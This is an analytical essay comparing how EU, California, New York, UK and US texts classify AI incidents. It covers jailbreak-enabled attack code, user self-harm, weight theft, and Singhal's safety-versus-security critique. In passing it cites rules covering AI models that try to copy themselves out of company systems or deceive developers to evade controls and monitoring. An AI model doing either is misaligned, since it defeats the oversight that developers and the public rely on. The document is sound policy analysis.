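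The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. Companies can follow a voluntary code as evidence that they meet these duties, though it is not conclusive proof. According to *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the code's safety and security chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

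In that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues divide protective measures into two groups. *Safety mitigations* include refusal training, filters and access limited to vetted users, and they must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". *Security mitigations* deal with "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The Code therefore classes resistance to jailbreaks as safety and protection of a model's *weights*, the numerical parameters it learns in training, as security. Khlaaf's direction test gives the same result. The drafters also avoid calling the study of how a model might lead to harm "threat modelling", because that term already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

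The code treats attackers differently in the two groups. For security, a company has to name the attackers it plans to withstand. These must include outsiders roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out of the company's systems. For jailbreaks, the code gives no such figures. Testers must be as skilled as whoever is likely to misuse the model, so the company has to decide how capable the user in B might be. A company does not have to protect the weights of a model weaker than one anybody can download, by the same reasoning as uplift.

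When something goes wrong, the code no longer separates safety from security. It calls every reportable event a "serious incident" and sets the deadline by the kind of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights

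The time starts when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that it contributed. If the AI Act defines a term, the Act's definition prevails over the code's.

Writing the code in B is not an incident by itself. If the user attacks a hospital with it, the developer has five days to report the incident, or two days if the disruption is serious and irreversible. The report must eventually explain what the user typed and how they bypassed the safeguards, so the jailbreak appears as a cause of the incident.

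C is reportable if the user comes to serious harm, even if the harm is purely psychological. But the company may not have examined this danger before release. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks. The closest one is harmful manipulation, which concerns "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The code lists public mental health only among the examples that companies must consider when looking for further risks.

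### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
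- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A *catastrophic risk* involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or committed a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

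That last condition seems to exclude B. A person who gets code from a model and runs it himself is supervising the attack, so even $2 billion of damage would not qualify. It might qualify if he gave an AI agent a target and left it to work alone. The exclusion is surprising because the Legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". If a criminal uses the model as a tool, the definition covers him only when he wants one of the listed weapons.

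C is not reportable either, because it involves one person and because a model that gives in to a persistent user has not escaped anyone's control in the ordinary sense. The theft of model weights is reportable only once somebody is hurt, so a thief could sell copies for months before the theft had to be reported. The largest developers must, however, publish how they protect unreleased weights.

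The Legislature also excludes risks from information that is publicly available, in much the same form, from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous help by pointing out that another company's model gives it too, which avoids a weakness of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this version brings some key definitions into line with California's. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, so B, C and stolen weights are classified the same way under both.

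California and New York differ mainly in how quickly developers must report an incident. California allows 15 days from its discovery. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person (in B, the user) was responsible for the harm.

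| Event | EU code: "serious incident" | California and New York: "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| B. The model writes attack code that nobody uses | No | No |
| B. The user attacks a hospital with the code | Yes, within five days, or two for serious and irreversible disruption | No, because a person directs the attack |
| C. The user seriously harms himself | Yes, within 15 days, or ten if he dies | No |
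| Someone steals the weights and nobody is hurt | Yes, within five days | No |
| Someone steals the weights and a person is injured as a result | Yes, within five days | Yes |

The 2026 break-ins would probably also fall under some of these texts but not others. The EU code would cover them if the breaches were serious enough. The state laws cover the kind of conduct involved, an unsupervised cyberattack, but nobody has reported injuries or damage close to $1 billion.

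### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Even so, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work "won't change".

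His statement is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute in 2023, wanted it to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, feared that a range of harms would be neglected and said it was unclear whether anyone else would address them.

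Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing remedies for discrimination. This partly answers Birtwistle, although Kyle did not say that any of them would test leading models for bias. He also wrote that the institute could not ignore risks from the models themselves, so its work was not limited to criminals and hostile states. Neither the announcement nor the letter clearly covers C, because a user who harms himself is neither a criminal nor a threat to the country.

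"Security" in the new name doesn't mean what most specialists mean by it. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports general agreement that AI security means protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoned training data. The British institute mainly studies what people could do to the public with a model, or what the model might do by itself. It would be interested in B because of the danger to hospitals, even if the model had no safeguard to break.

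In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute raised a separate objection. It saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation as a move towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned that the models' own cyber weaknesses could then threaten national security.

The United States followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped "safety" but did not add "security". The centre kept the job of evaluating models for national security risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A few months earlier, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, had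 told Axios he worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, when it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concentrates on cyberattacks and does not contain the word "safety". Officials are to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

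This access is voluntary, and the order states that its section on new models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the government used a different power, export controls, against Fable 5.

The order deals with B mostly through defence and prosecution. It directs agencies to strengthen the defences of likely victims, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers. Neither measure depends on whether the model's refusal counts as a safety or a security feature. The order contains nothing comparable for C. Its stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, which presumably covers model weights, but the order does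 not require a developer to report losing them.

### Whether these laws are really about security

Singhal argues that company safety frameworks, and the laws that require companies to publish and follow them, provide security but call it safety, because they measure risk against the developer's policy rather than against what society tolerates. The developer sets the thresholds at which a model needs more protection and then judges whether that protection is sufficient. For example, Meta's framework allows a model to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides which levels are acceptable.

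Singhal adds that keeping a model inside its limits never shows that the remaining risk is tolerable, because the danger also depends on who uses the model and what tools are connected to it. The safeguards may therefore reassure people without making the system safe. He classes them as security mechanisms, which can contribute to safety but do not establish it.

Much in the legal texts supports him. The EU code lets each company define and justify its own levels of risk. California requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use but doesn't set any. In New York, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. That is very close to enforcing an owner's policy, and it could penalise a company with strict rules for a lapse that laxer rules would allow.

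Singhal also wants incident reports to identify who made the decisions that led to a failure. California's reporting form is only required to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The EU code comes closer. It calls for reports to include the chain of events behind an incident, and a company must separately explain how it decided to release the model.

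Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is weaker evidence for his view than he suggests. He says it made the shift from safety to security explicit, but by security the government meant national security and protection from crime. Both concern harm to the public and have little to do with a developer's policy.

Several of these texts define the outcome by deaths, injuries or damage, which is the best reply to Singhal. Elected legislatures chose the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, and a developer cannot change them. California, for example, counts the theft of model weights only if someone is hurt. If it were enforcing developers' policies, the theft would count as soon as the thief got in. The provision on deceptive models fits Singhal's account better, because it concerns a model that gets round its developer's controls, but even there the deception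 must materially increase catastrophic risk.

The EU code obliges every signatory to assess four named risks, so his complaint that developers select the risk categories is also too broad. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators and allow a safety margin in case people get round their safeguards. They must also send their reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

The reply works better for incidents than for releases. California's law uses the $1 billion figure to define which disasters count, but it doesn't specify how likely one may be before a company has to hold back its model. One developer might accept a chance of one in a thousand and another only one in a million, and both could comply. The EU code forbids release unless the risk is acceptable, but the company judges that by criteria it wrote itself. Singhal is therefore largely right about how these texts govern model releases,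 but mostly wrong about how they define an incident.

The executive order fits neither half of his distinction well. The developer does not write the policy, because the NSA sets the threshold. But the test is classified, so the public cannot see what level of danger the government considers significant.

Legislatures can also leave gaps that no developer created. Suppose a company in California follows its own framework exactly, but a user still gets attack code from its model and does $2 billion of damage with it. The state's definition of a critical safety incident does not cover the attack. The victims could still sue, and a court would then judge the model by a standard that the company did not write.
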